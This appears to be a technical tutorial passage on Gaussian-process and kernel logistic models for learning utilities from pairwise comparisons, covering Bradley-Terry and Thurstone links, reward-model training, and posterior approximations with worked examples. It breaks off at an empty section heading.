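# Gaussian-process and kernel logistic models of pairwise preference learning

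## Utilities, comparisons and kernels: the background

Preference learning is the part of statistics and machine learning that uses people's choices to estimate what they want. The data are usually pairwise comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two items. Food scientists adopted these comparisons because tasters tire, and two samples are easier to judge than ten. AI developers now use them to learn which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Gaussian-process and kernel logistic models use pairwise comparisons to estimate a utility, an unobserved score f(x) for each item x. Items with higher scores tend to win. Both models use a kernel, a function that specifies how closely the utilities of two items should vary together, and both can estimate the uncertainty of each prediction.

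Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, describe a fictional householder, Alice, who compares room temperatures two at a time. Suppose we know only that she picks 19 °C over 15 °C. If Alice never errs, then her utility f is larger at 19 °C than at 15 °C. We can't infer from this choice how much larger it is, whether she would choose the same way tomorrow, or what she thinks of 20 °C. A noise model describes how consistently she chooses, and the kernel relates her utility at 20 °C to her utility at the temperatures she compared. Estimating the size of the difference requires both.

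### From two noisy utilities to a probability

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that the same observer, shown the same pair twice, may answer differently. He concluded that the inner response to an item fluctuates, and he spaced his psychological scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. His general law allows each item its own spread and lets the fluctuations of two items correlate. The simplest version, which he called Case V, gives every item the same spread s, and with uncorrelated fluctuations the probability follows in two steps. Item A wins when f(A) plus its noise exceeds f(B) plus its noise, which happens when the noise of B minus the noise of A is smaller than f(A) − f(B). The difference of two independent normal variables with spread s is again normal, with spread √2·s. Hence

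P(A beats B) = Φ( (f(A) − f(B)) / (√2·s) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. An item one spread above its rival wins about 76 per cent of the time. Statisticians call Φ the probit link, a link function being any S-shaped curve that turns a difference of utilities into a probability of preference.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the logistic counterpart in 1952. As Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, tells it, they gave each item a positive "worth" and simply postulated that A beats B with probability a/(a + b), where a and b are the two worths. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same formula for chess players in the late 1920s. Taking f as the logarithm of the worth and dividing through by a gives

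P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(f(A) − f(B))) = σ(f(A) − f(B)),

the logistic link.

This formula also follows from noisy utilities, provided the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve for which the probability of staying below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, give the calculation. The noisy utility of A stays below x with probability exp(−a·e^(−x)), and that of B with probability exp(−b·e^(−x)). A wins if B lands below wherever A lands, so one averages B's probability over the distribution of A:

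P(A beats B) = ∫ exp(−b·e^(−x)) · a·e^(−x) exp(−a·e^(−x)) dx = a ∫ e^(−x) exp(−(a + b)·e^(−x)) dx.

Substituting t = e^(−x) turns the last integral into ∫ exp(−(a + b)t) dt from zero to infinity, which equals 1/(a + b). This gives the Bradley-Terry formula.

One psychological argument for choosing between normal and Gumbel noise depends on how a sensation arises. If it is the average of many small stimuli, its distribution tends to the normal; if it is the strongest of them, it typically tends to the Gumbel. In practice the choice rarely matters much. Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar, and after rescaling the probit and logistic curves differ by less than 0.01 everywhere. The difference matters more in the tails, where the model is confident. If the judge picks the other item there, the logistic penalty grows in proportion to the difference in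 utility and the probit penalty roughly with its square, so a careless click affects a probit fit more.

A taste test that Bradley reanalyses shows how utilities can predict comparisons that nobody made. Tasters made 372 comparisons among four variants of one product, and the fitted worths were 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. Tasters preferred variant 2 to variant 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80 per cent, and the fitted model gives 83 per cent. They never compared variants 3 and 4, but the model still gives variant 3 a 62 per cent chance of being preferred to variant 4, because tasters had compared both with variants 1 and 2.

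That inference works only if log-odds are additive. If A beats B 73 per cent of the time (log-odds of 1) and B beats C equally often, A must beat C 88 per cent of the time (log-odds of 2). More generally, *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that exact Bradley-Terry scores exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of items. Meeting this condition does not make the scores a measure of quality, because a utility measures an item's tendency to win comparisons for whatever reason. The same paper notes that a systematic taste for familiar formats or concise answers also fits Bradley-Terry scores.

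Developers of language models are now the largest users of the formula. A reward model is a neural network, usually a fine-tuned language model, that takes a prompt (the user's request) and a candidate answer and outputs a single score. In the standard recipe, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), engineers add a small linear layer to a language model's final hidden state, collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, and minimise −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. This loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry likelihood, with a network replacing Bradley and Terry's short list of worths. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

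### What comparisons leave undetermined

If a chooser never errs, her utilities tell us very little beyond the order of her preferences. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that any increasing transformation of Alice's utility represents her preferences equally well. When her choices are noisy, we can also estimate how far apart two utilities are. If she picks 19 °C over 15 °C on 76 days out of 100, that frequency gives the size of the gap in utility, in units of her own inconsistency.

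Both formulas contain only f(A) − f(B), so adding the same constant to every utility changes no probability, and no amount of data can determine that constant. Thurstone called the origin of his scale arbitrary and set one specimen to zero. Bradley made the worths sum to one, which also fixes the constant, because multiplying every worth by the same number adds a constant to every logarithm.

A reward model has one free constant per prompt when both answers in every training pair belong to the same prompt. Any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt can be added to the scores, because it cancels in every term of the loss. The recipe current when ChatGPT appeared used 33,000 prompts for the reward model, so it left 33,000 free constants. If an answer about tax law scores 3.1 and a limerick scores 2.4, we can't conclude from the comparisons that the tax answer is better, because any offset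 between the two prompts came from the network and its training procedure. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) analyses comparisons across prompts. Each such comparison would link the constants of two prompts, and once the links connect all the prompts, only one free constant remains.

The estimated difference between two utilities can also grow without bound. Maximum likelihood fits the Bradley-Terry model by making the observed choices as probable as possible. With only Alice's one choice, the probability σ(f(19) − f(15)) keeps rising as the gap grows, so the best fit is an infinite gap. The same happens whenever some group of items has never lost to the rest, which is why Hamilton and colleagues assume that in every split of the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Sparse data often violate this assumption, and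 something other than the comparisons must then keep the utilities finite.

### Kernels, Gaussian processes and the function norm

In the models treated here, the kernel does the holding. Formally, a kernel is a symmetric function k(x, x') whose table of values over any finite set of items, the Gram matrix, is positive semidefinite: no weighted sum of the utilities can come out with a negative variance. The standard example is the squared-exponential kernel,

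k(x, x') = exp(−(x − x')² / 2ℓ²),

where the length-scale ℓ sets how far similarity reaches. (Some texts write γ² for 2ℓ².) With ℓ = 2 °C, three temperatures on a line give this Gram matrix:

| | 15 °C | 19 °C | 20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | 1 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 19 °C | 0.14 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 20 °C | 0.04 | 0.88 | 1 |

*Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) defines a Gaussian process as a random function whose values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution, with the kernel values as their covariances. Used as a prior, it describes which utility functions are plausible before Alice has answered any questions. Chu and Ghahramani's 2005 preference model places this prior on the utility.

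Alice's one choice now also changes the predictions for pairs she has not compared. With no noise and a prior mean of zero, 20 °C starts with a 50 per cent chance of having a higher utility than 15 °C. The prior correlation between f(19) − f(15) and f(20) − f(15) is 0.94. For two jointly normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ, the probability that one is positive given that the other is positive is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. So once 19 °C has beaten 15 °C, the chance for 20 °C rises to 89 per cent. The chance that 25 °C has a higher utility than 10 °C, both far from any temperature she has judged, rises only from 50 to 51 per cent.

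That 89 per cent depends heavily on the length-scale ℓ. It falls to 69 per cent if ℓ is reduced to half a degree. With no smoothness, it would be 67 per cent, because 15 °C appears in both pairs and its loss in the observed one still lowers its estimated utility.

The same kernel also yields a measure of size for functions. If f is a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on points x₁, x₂, … with weights c₁, c₂, …, then its squared function norm is

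‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The norm grows when a function takes large values and also when it is rough. The smallest-norm function with utilities −1, 1 and 1 at the three earlier temperatures, 15, 19 and 20 °C, has a squared norm of 2.3. If the last utility is −1 instead, the function has to drop by 2 within one degree, and its squared norm rises to 20.3, although both functions agree with Alice's choice.

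The Gaussian process prior gives lower density to rougher utilities, which the norm also penalises. Its log-density at the three temperatures is minus half the squared norm, plus a constant, so the smoother set of utilities is about 8,000 times as dense under the prior as the rougher one. The norm also determines the overall level of the utilities, because comparisons determine only the differences between them. Utilities of 0, 2 and 2 imply the same choice probabilities as −1, 1 and 1 but have a larger squared norm, 4.3, so the fit favours −1, 1 and 1 even though no comparison can distinguish the two sets.

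Rasmussen and Williams, in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, state that in ordinary regression, where the data are noisy measurements of the function itself, the mean of the Gaussian-process posterior is the function that minimises half the squared norm plus the sum of squared errors divided by twice the noise variance. With preference data, the negative logarithm of the probit or logistic probability replaces the squared-error term, and the squared norm remains as the penalty. Kanagawa and colleagues show that a random draw from a Gaussian process has, with probability one, no finite norm when the kernel's function space is infinite-dimensional, as it is for the squared-exponential kernel on a line. The estimate does have a finite norm, and is smoother than the functions drawn from the prior.

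### Overfitting, and two reasons for a prediction near 50 per cent

Log loss is the average of −log P over comparisons, where P is the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. Always predicting 50 per cent gives a log loss of 0.69. Overfitting in a preference model is the gap between its log loss on the training comparisons and on new ones. *Ranking accuracy*, the share of comparisons in which the higher-scoring item won, can be the same on both sets even when the log-loss gap is large.

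A logistic model can overfit without losing accuracy on test data. Suppose a model ranks 80 per cent of pairs correctly in both training and test data, always with a utility difference of 5 when it is right. In training, its errors are near-ties, with a difference of 0.1 in favour of the wrong item, and the log loss is 0.15. On the test pairs, it is as confident when wrong as when right, with a difference of 5, and the loss is 1.01, worse than coin-flipping. This may be harmless for picking the better of two answers, but it will badly mislead anyone who relies on the probabilities. Reward-model builders guard against overfitting mostly by stopping training early. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a single pass through the data as the most common practice.

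Even a model that has not overfitted will often predict something close to 50 per cent, for two different reasons. The first is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data. The 51 per cent for 25 °C against 10 °C is an example. Alice may well have a strong view, which a few questions about temperatures near 10 and 25 would reveal. In regression, the spread of a Gaussian-process posterior at a point likewise shrinks towards zero as observations surround it. The second reason is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness of the judgements themselves, as when Thurstone's observer repeatedly compares the same two handwriting specimens and keeps changing the verdict. If the two specimens are equally good, the prediction will stay at 50 per cent even after ten thousand more comparisons. The predicted probability alone cannot separate the two cases, but the spread of the utility difference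 can, because it is wide for Alice's untested temperatures and narrow around zero for the handwriting.

What counts as noise depends on the model's inputs. Bradley describes two judges who compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. Pork from the first diet won 1 of its 10 comparisons with one judge and 7 of 10 with the other, or 8 of 20 overall. A test on the pooled data shows no sign of a preference among the diets (a chi-square of 1.07 on 2 degrees of freedom). The test for disagreement between the judges gives a chi-square of 8.30, also on 2 degrees of freedom, and a value that large would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. A model could learn most of this disagreement if it took the judge as an input, but would otherwise have to treat it as noise.

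## The Gaussian-process preference model

*Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) combines Thurstone's normal noise with a Gaussian-process prior on the utility. The model uses a list of comparisons to predict the probability that the judge will prefer one item to the other in any pair.

### From the prior to a prediction

Suppose the data contain m comparisons among n distinct items, and let f be the vector of the items' unknown utilities. Under the prior, f is jointly normal with mean zero and covariance equal to the Gram matrix Σ. Its negative log density is, up to a constant, ½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f, which is half the squared norm from the temperature example.

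The likelihood is Thurstone's Case V. If the judge preferred item v to item u, and each utility carries normal noise of variance σ², the probability of that outcome was

Φ(z), where z = (f(v) − f(u)) / (√2σ).

Chu and Ghahramani multiply these probabilities over all m comparisons, which assumes that every comparison has its own fresh noise. Bayes' rule then makes the posterior density proportional to prior times likelihood, and its negative logarithm is, up to a constant,

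S(f) = ½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f − [ln Φ(z₁) + … + ln Φ(zₘ)].

The utilities that minimise S are the peak of the posterior, f_MAP.

S is convex, so there is no false minimum in which a search could get stuck. To see this, let φ be the normal density and h(z) = φ(z)/Φ(z). The slope of −ln Φ(z) is −h(z), and its second derivative is

w(z) = h(z)² + z·h(z),

which lies between 0 and 1 for every z. If we move the utilities in some direction y, one comparison adds w(z)·(y_v − y_u)²/(2σ²) to the curvature of S, and this can't be negative. The prior adds yᵀΣ⁻¹y, which can't be negative either. Newton's method, which repeatedly jumps to the minimum of a local quadratic fit, usually finds the peak in a few steps.

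Setting the slope of S to zero gives f_MAP = Σβ. The weight βᵢ of an item is a running total: add h(z)/(√2σ) for every comparison the item won and subtract it for every comparison it lost. The estimated utility of any item x is then

μ(x) = β₁k(x, x₁) + … + βₙk(x, xₙ).

Upsets move this estimate far more than expected results do. A win with z = 3, which is nearly certain under the fitted utilities, has h = 0.004, while a win with z = −3 has h = 3.3. Each comparison adds an amount to one weight and subtracts the same amount from another, so the weights always sum to zero.

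The penalised fit so far gives one number per item. The Laplace approximation also estimates the uncertainty around each number. It replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. The covariance matrix of this distribution is (Σ⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹, where the n × n matrix Λ sums the curvature contributed by each comparison. Each comparison adds w(z)/(2σ²) to the diagonal entries of its two items and subtracts the same amount from the two off-diagonal entries for that pair.

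To predict a comparison between items r and s, let Σₜ be their 2 × 2 prior covariance matrix and let kₜ hold their kernel values with the n training items. The approximate posterior covariance of f(r) and f(s) is

Σₜ − kₜᵀ(Σ + Λ⁻¹)⁻¹kₜ.

The second term is the part of the prior variance that the comparisons have removed. (As written, Λ⁻¹ does not exist, because adding a constant to every utility leaves every z unchanged. Chu and Ghahramani suggest adding a small "jitter" to the diagonal. One can also replace (Σ + Λ⁻¹)⁻¹ with the equivalent Λ(I + ΣΛ)⁻¹, which needs no inverse of Λ.)

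Let V be the variance of f(r) − f(s) under this covariance. The new comparison brings noise of its own, with variance 2σ². Item r wins if a normal variable with mean μ(r) − μ(s) and variance 2σ² + V comes out positive, so

P(r beats s) = Φ( (μ(r) − μ(s)) / √(2σ² + V) ).

The expression under the square root includes both 2σ², for the judge's inconsistency, and V, for the uncertainty that remains after the comparisons. A larger V moves the probability towards one half without changing which item is more likely to be preferred. Chu and Ghahramani choose σ and the kernel's length-scale by maximising the marginal likelihood, using a formula from the Laplace approximation.

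### Why the cost depends on items

Comparisons affect the calculation only through β and Λ. One more comparison between items already in the data changes two entries of β and four of Λ, but the matrices stay n × n. Summing these contributions takes time proportional to m, but most of the computing time goes to factorising an n × n matrix, which takes on the order of n³ operations. Adding comparisons among the same items leaves the factorisation work unchanged, but doubling the number of items multiplies it by eight.

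The 2005 paper compared the Gaussian process with a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. The size of the support vector machine grows with the number of comparisons. Chu and Ghahramani timed both methods on a collection of 201 documents, increasing the training set from 100 to 1,000 comparisons. The time for the support vector machine grew roughly as the number of comparisons to the power 2.2, so ten times the data took about 160 times as long, while the time for the Gaussian process hardly changed.

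The saving requires items that appear repeatedly. If every comparison involves two new items, as when a developer collects two answers to each prompt and compares them once, then n = 2m and the Gaussian process has the larger matrix.

### One comparison, worked exactly

With a single comparison, the model's predictions have a closed form, so we can check the Laplace approximation against the exact answer. Our example has three items on a line, at positions 0, 1 and 3, and a squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 1 and variance 1. The kernel values are 0.607 for items 0 and 1, 0.135 for items 1 and 3, and 0.011 for items 0 and 3. We set 2σ² = 1, so the noise in a utility difference has variance 1. Item 1 has beaten item 0 once.

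The judge's answer means that one noisy difference, f(1) − f(0) plus noise, was positive. To predict another answer, we need the probability P that a second difference, with fresh noise, is also positive. Before the data come in, the two noisy differences are jointly normal with mean zero, so the arcsine rule from the temperature example gives P = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is their correlation.

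The variance of f(1) − f(0) is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.607 = 0.787, and the noise raises it to 1.787. If the same comparison is repeated, the two noisy differences share the utilities but not the noise, so their covariance is 0.787. Their correlation is therefore ρ = 0.787/1.787 = 0.440, and one win raises the predicted probability of winning the repeat from 0.5 to P = 0.645.

For item 3 against item 0, the covariance with the observed difference is 0.135 − 0.011 − 0.607 + 1 = 0.518. The noisy difference between items 3 and 0 has variance 2.978, so ρ = 0.518/√(1.787 × 2.978) = 0.224 and P = 0.572. Most of the covariance comes from item 0's loss, and item 3's weak resemblance to the winner adds only a little. Item 3 is preferred to item 1 with probability 0.461. For two items far from these three and from each other, ρ is zero and P is 0.5.

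The Laplace calculation is also short here because the likelihood depends only on g = f(1) − f(0). The posterior peak solves g/0.787 = h(g), which gives g = 0.430, h = 0.546 and w = 0.533. The approximate variance is 1/(1/0.787 + 0.533) = 0.555. For a repeat of the same comparison, the predicted probability is Φ(0.430/√1.555) = 0.635, while the exact value is 0.645. For item 3 against item 0, the prediction is 0.566 and the exact value is 0.572.

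The Laplace approximation is too cautious in both cases because the true posterior is skewed. The density of g after the comparison is twice the prior density times Φ(g). The factor Φ(g) shrinks the left side of the prior density and leaves the right side almost unchanged, so the posterior mean (0.470) is higher than the peak (0.430). Laplace centres its normal distribution on the peak. An error of one percentage point would rarely matter, but the error is much larger when the judge is more consistent, as the last part of this section shows.

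### The 2005 experiments

Chu and Ghahramani tested the model on five standard regression datasets, in which every item has features and a known numerical target. In each pair, they labelled the item with the higher target as preferred. For each dataset they randomly drew between 100 and 1,000 training pairs and 20,000 test pairs, and repeated this 20 times. They compared the model with constraint classification, a method from Har-Peled and colleagues that converts each comparison into one positive and one negative example and trains a support vector machine on them. Both methods used the squared-exponential kernel with a single length-scale. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each method ordered wrongly, with the standard deviation over the 20 draws.

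| Dataset | Training pairs | Features | Support vector machine | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrimidines | 100 | 27 | 16.01 ± 2.29 | 14.43 ± 2.02 |
| Triazines | 300 | 60 | 20.37 ± 1.32 | 17.78 ± 0.97 |
| MachineCpu | 500 | 6 | 15.31 ± 1.26 | 12.12 ± 1.49 |
| BostonHouse | 700 | 13 | 13.30 ± 1.08 | 12.85 ± 0.46 |
| Abalone | 1,000 | 10 | 18.76 ± 0.35 | 17.29 ± 0.38 |

The Gaussian process had the lower average error on all five datasets. The difference was significant at the 1 per cent level on Triazines, MachineCpu and Abalone. On MachineCpu, the Gaussian process made about 640 fewer mistakes in 20,000 pairs.

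The 201 documents in the timing test came from OHSUMED, a collection of medical references that experts had graded as definitely, possibly or not relevant to a query. On this collection, the two methods nearly tied at every training size. Both used a linear kernel on 576 word frequencies, so both fitted a weighted sum of those frequencies, which probably explains the similar results.

The paper also extends the model to preferences among labels, such as which category best suits an item, by giving each label its own Gaussian process. The extension predicted label preferences significantly better than the support vector machine on two of the five classification datasets. In a simulated task where an agent ranks up to ten actions by expected utility, the Gaussian process was clearly better, especially with many actions. Chu and Ghahramani suspect that the support vector machine did worse because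 its input space grows with the number of labels.

These results support using the model to rank items, but they provide little evidence about the quality of its uncertainty estimates. The predicted probability exceeds one half whenever μ(r) exceeds μ(s), regardless of V, so the error rate would be the same if every variance were wrong by a factor of ten. The simulated judge in the five regression tasks also made no errors, so there was no aleatoric uncertainty to estimate. The Gaussian process was tuned by marginal likelihood and the support vector machine by five-fold cross-validation over a grid, so some of the gap between them may come from the tuning.

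### What replaced the Laplace step

Later work mostly kept the prior and the likelihood but computed the posterior differently, mainly by expectation propagation, variational inference or sampling from the exact posterior.

Expectation propagation, which Thomas Minka introduced in 2001, replaces the Φ(z) for each comparison with a normal-shaped factor. The algorithm removes one factor, puts the true Φ(z) back, computes the mean and variance of the result, and adjusts the factor so that the normal approximation has the same mean and variance. It cycles through the comparisons this way until nothing changes. In the one-comparison example, this takes a single step and yields the exact mean and variance of g, 0.470 and 0.566. The prediction for a repeat becomes 0.646, off by a tenth of a percentage point.

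Matching the first two moments of the posterior usually covers its mass better than matching its peak, as *Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification* (2020) explains. The standard comparison of these methods, by Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), was for classification. In *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems*, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020) summarise its conclusion that expectation propagation is always the most accurate method and the one to choose unless a running time slightly longer than Laplace's is unacceptable.

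Variational inference approximates the posterior with the normal distribution that has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from it. This divergence measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. In its usual form, it heavily penalises probability placed where the posterior has almost none, so the fitted normal tends to be too narrow. Variational inference can handle large datasets when combined with inducing points, a small set of representative inputs whose utilities summarise the whole function, because computation time then grows only in proportion to the size of the data. Benavoli and Azzimonti use this combination to fit a movie recommender.

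The third route uses the exact posterior instead of a normal distribution. In *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020), Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga proved that the exact posterior of the probit preference model belongs to a known family, the skew-Gaussian processes. A skew-normal distribution is the distribution of a normal variable given that another, correlated normal variable is positive. The posterior after a comparison has this form because the utilities and their noisy difference are normal, and the judge's answer tells us that the difference was positive. With m comparisons, all m differences are positive, and the posterior can be skewed in m directions.

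The result leads to a simple way of sampling. The comparisons reveal the signs of the noisy differences but not their sizes, so the sampler fills in the sizes:

1. Draw all m noisy differences from their joint normal distribution, restricted to the region where every one of them is positive.
2. Treat these values as ordinary numerical measurements and compute the utilities of any items by standard Gaussian-process regression, adding the remaining normal spread.

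The restricted draw is the only difficult step. If a program drew from the full normal distribution and discarded draws that broke a constraint, it would almost never succeed with a hundred comparisons. Benavoli and colleagues use linear elliptical slice sampling instead. The algorithm forms an ellipse from the current valid point and a new unrestricted draw, computes which arcs satisfy all the constraints, and picks a random point on those arcs, so it never rejects a draw. The sampled differences don't depend on the items to be predicted, so a program can reuse them for every new prediction.

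In one of Benavoli and Azzimonti's examples, Alice answers 19 questions about room temperature, none involving 18 °C, and errs on two of them. The sampled posterior for f(20) − f(18) has substantial mass on both sides of zero, so which temperature she prefers remains uncertain. After 40 comparisons, the model gives a probability of nearly 1 that she prefers 20 °C to 18 °C, which is correct.

"Exact" here describes the form of the posterior. Its values still come from simulation, because they depend on the probability that many correlated normal variables are all positive. For up to three variables, this probability can be calculated with arcsines, but there is no general closed formula for more. In the earlier example, if item 1 beats item 0 twice, the probability of a third win is the probability of three positive differences divided by the probability of two, 0.234/0.323, or 0.725. Benavoli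 and Azzimonti note that the logistic link gives no analytical posterior of this kind, so its users must rely on more general approximation or sampling methods.

The sampler also gets no speed advantage from repeated items, because it has to factorise an m × m matrix with one row for each comparison. Its running time therefore grows with the cube of the number of comparisons. In timing tests on classification problems with 1,000 to 4,500 data points, Benavoli and colleagues found Laplace the fastest of five methods, while their sampler became faster than expectation propagation at around 2,200 points. *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes* (Takeno and colleagues, 2023) reports that Gibbs sampling, which redraws one noisy difference at a time while holding the others fixed, is faster than this sampler.

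### When the Laplace error matters

The error depends on how consistent the judge is. The table gives predictions for the same three items and single comparison with the noise variance 2σ² at 1 and at 0.01. The expectation-propagation and Laplace figures follow from the formulas above.

| Noise variance 2σ² | Prediction | Exact | Expectation propagation | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | item 1 beats item 0 again | 0.645 | 0.646 | 0.635 |
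| 1 | item 3 beats item 0 | 0.572 | 0.572 | 0.566 |
| 0.01 | item 1 beats item 0 again | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.734 |
| 0.01 | item 3 beats item 0 | 0.635 | 0.636 | 0.546 |

A judge this consistent will almost certainly repeat the verdict, and the exact model gives 95 per cent. Laplace gives 73.

The cause is the shape of the posterior. With little noise, a single win nearly rules out negative values of g but has almost no effect on the relative plausibility of the positive ones. The prior gives more weight to small differences, so the posterior peaks just above zero, at g = 0.23, while its mean is 0.70. The density falls steeply below the peak. The Laplace approximation uses the curvature at the peak for the whole distribution, which gives g a standard deviation of 0.35 when the true value is 0.54. The resulting normal distribution is too narrow and centred too low. It gives a 26 per cent chance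 that item 0 is the better item, when the true posterior chance is under 4 per cent.

In this example, expectation propagation gets the mean and standard deviation right but misses the rematch probability by five percentage points. A Gaussian with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.54 must place about 10 per cent of its mass below zero. This fits the results of Takeno and colleagues, who find that the Laplace approximation fails at low noise, where the peak lies far from the mean. They also find that expectation propagation estimates means and intervals well but misjudges the probabilities of comparisons when these are close to 0 or 1.

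Benavoli and colleagues are more critical of expectation propagation, writing that it tends to overestimate uncertainty, while Laplace underestimates it. Part of the disagreement may come from their test cases. One example combines numerical measurements with 30 comparisons and sets the noise variance to 0.001 against a prior variance of 1, which represents an extremely consistent judge. In the region covered only by comparisons, Laplace heavily underestimated both the mean and the range of the utility, and expectation propagation increased its variance to fit the skewed posterior. All three posteriors coincided where there were numerical measurements.

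The Laplace approximation is adequate when the judge's noise is about as large as the spread of the utilities. It is also adequate when the judge has given conflicting answers about the same pairs, because these limit the difference in utility from both sides and make the posterior closer to normal. Its error matters less when only a ranking is needed. In the small example, it orders the three items correctly at both noise levels. The error does harm when someone relies on the probabilities themselves or when a program uses the posterior's spread to choose its next question.

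Many researchers accept the error for convenience. *DT-PBO* (2025), which fits decision trees to comparisons, notes that the exact posterior is a skew-Gaussian process but uses Laplace because it is computationally simpler. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026) attributes its likelihood to Chu and Ghahramani and leaves an extension to skew-Gaussian processes for future work. Even Benavoli and Azzimonti, who sample from the exact posterior for predictions, use Laplace for the marginal likelihood when they choose kernel settings.

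A wrong assumption about the noise can do more damage than any of these approximations. The product of Φ(z) terms is valid only if the noise is drawn afresh for each comparison. But a disturbance may belong to the item and stay the same in every comparison that involves it, such as a draught on the day Alice tried 19 °C. Her verdicts on 19 °C then share one error, and asking more questions about that trial won't average it out. In the three-item example, a repeated comparison would then give the same answer with probability 1, not 0.645.

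Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated this case with 16 temperatures, each with one fixed disturbance, and 80 comparisons. The standard model fitted the disturbances as if they were part of Alice's utility, so it estimated the wrong curve with uncertainty bands that were too narrow, even though its posterior was exact in form. A model that gives each item its own persistent noise term avoided this mistake. To choose between the two models, a user has to know how the comparisons were collected.

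## Kernel logistic regression on pairs

Kernel logistic regression uses the same kernel as the Gaussian-process model, but it returns one best utility function without a distribution around it. Suppose a judge made m comparisons, and in comparison i she preferred item aᵢ to item bᵢ. The estimate is the function f that minimises

J(f) = Σᵢ ln(1 + e^−(f(aᵢ) − f(bᵢ))) + (λ/2)‖f‖².

The sum is the Bradley-Terry loss also used to train reward models, and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty on the function norm. The loss is convex and the penalty is strictly convex, so J has a single minimum.

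In a preference bandit, a program repeatedly offers two options, observes which one the user prefers, and tries to find the best option quickly. *Bandits with Preference Feedback* (Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, 2024) and *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) both use kernel logistic regression to estimate the user's utility from these choices.

### One weight per comparison

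The space of functions that a kernel allows is usually infinite-dimensional, but the representer theorem reduces the search to m numbers. *A Generalized Representer Theorem* (Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola, 2001) proves this for any loss that depends only on the values of f at the training points, combined with any strictly increasing function of the norm. The proof for comparisons takes a few lines.

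The function norm comes with an inner product ⟨f, g⟩, which behaves like the dot product of two vectors, and ‖f‖² = ⟨f, f⟩. The inner product of f with the kernel function k(·, x) is simply f(x). Hence

f(aᵢ) − f(bᵢ) = ⟨f, δᵢ⟩, where δᵢ = k(·, aᵢ) − k(·, bᵢ).

Now split f into a weighted sum of the δᵢ and a remainder v that is orthogonal to all of them. The remainder changes none of the m utility differences, so it has no effect on the loss, but it adds ‖v‖² to the squared norm. The minimiser therefore has no remainder:

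f = α₁δ₁ + … + αₘδₘ.

The inner product of two of these δ functions defines the pair kernel. For the pairs (a, b) and (c, d) it is

k(a, c) + k(b, d) − k(a, d) − k(b, c).

This is also the prior covariance between f(a) − f(b) and f(c) − f(d). The 0.518 that linked two comparisons in the three-item example was a value of this kernel.

Let K be the m × m Gram matrix of the pair kernel. The fitted utility differences are the entries of Kα, and the squared norm of f is αᵀKα, so the computer has to minimise

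Σᵢ ln(1 + e^−(Kα)ᵢ) + (λ/2) αᵀKα.

At the minimum of the objective, αᵢ = (1 − pᵢ)/λ, where pᵢ is the fitted probability of the choice the judge made. Upsets again get the most weight, but never more than 1/λ, whereas the corresponding quantity in the probit model has no upper bound.

In the three-item example, with λ = 1 and one win for item 1 over item 0, K is the single number 0.787. Solving α = 1 − σ(0.787α) gives α = 0.418. The utility difference is then 0.33, so item 1 has a 58 per cent chance of beating item 0 again. For item 3 against item 0, the difference is 0.418 × 0.518 = 0.22, so item 3 has a 55 per cent chance of winning.

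When items repeat, K can be much larger than the problem requires. Bradley's taste test would give a 372 × 372 matrix of rank at most three, because three differences among four variants determine all the others. Many sets of weights then produce the same f. Using one weight per item, as Chu and Ghahramani do, takes less computation.

### The penalty on the weights

In their statement of the representer theorem, Pásztor and colleagues start from the penalty (λ/2)‖f‖², as above, but change it to (λ/2)‖α‖² when they rewrite the problem in terms of the weights. Kayal and colleagues repeat this formula. It agrees with the correct penalty, (λ/2)αᵀKα, only if K is the identity matrix, which would mean that no two comparisons are related. Zhu and Hastie (2005) give the correct form in *Kernel Logistic Regression and the Import Vector Machine*.

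The error is easiest to see when the judge repeats a comparison. Suppose item 1 beats item 0 in all m trials. The correct penalty on a utility difference z is λz²/(2 × 0.787) for any m. With ‖α‖², the fit can spread the same difference over m equal weights, so the penalty is λz²/(2 × 0.787² × m), which shrinks with each repeated trial. With λ = 1, after one win, the predicted probability that item 1 beats item 0 is 58 per cent under the correct penalty and 57 per cent under ‖α‖². After ten straight wins, the probabilities are 81 and 95 per cent.

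The confidence bounds in both papers are for the version with the function norm, so the mistake mainly affects people who implement the formula as printed.

### Item norms and pair norms

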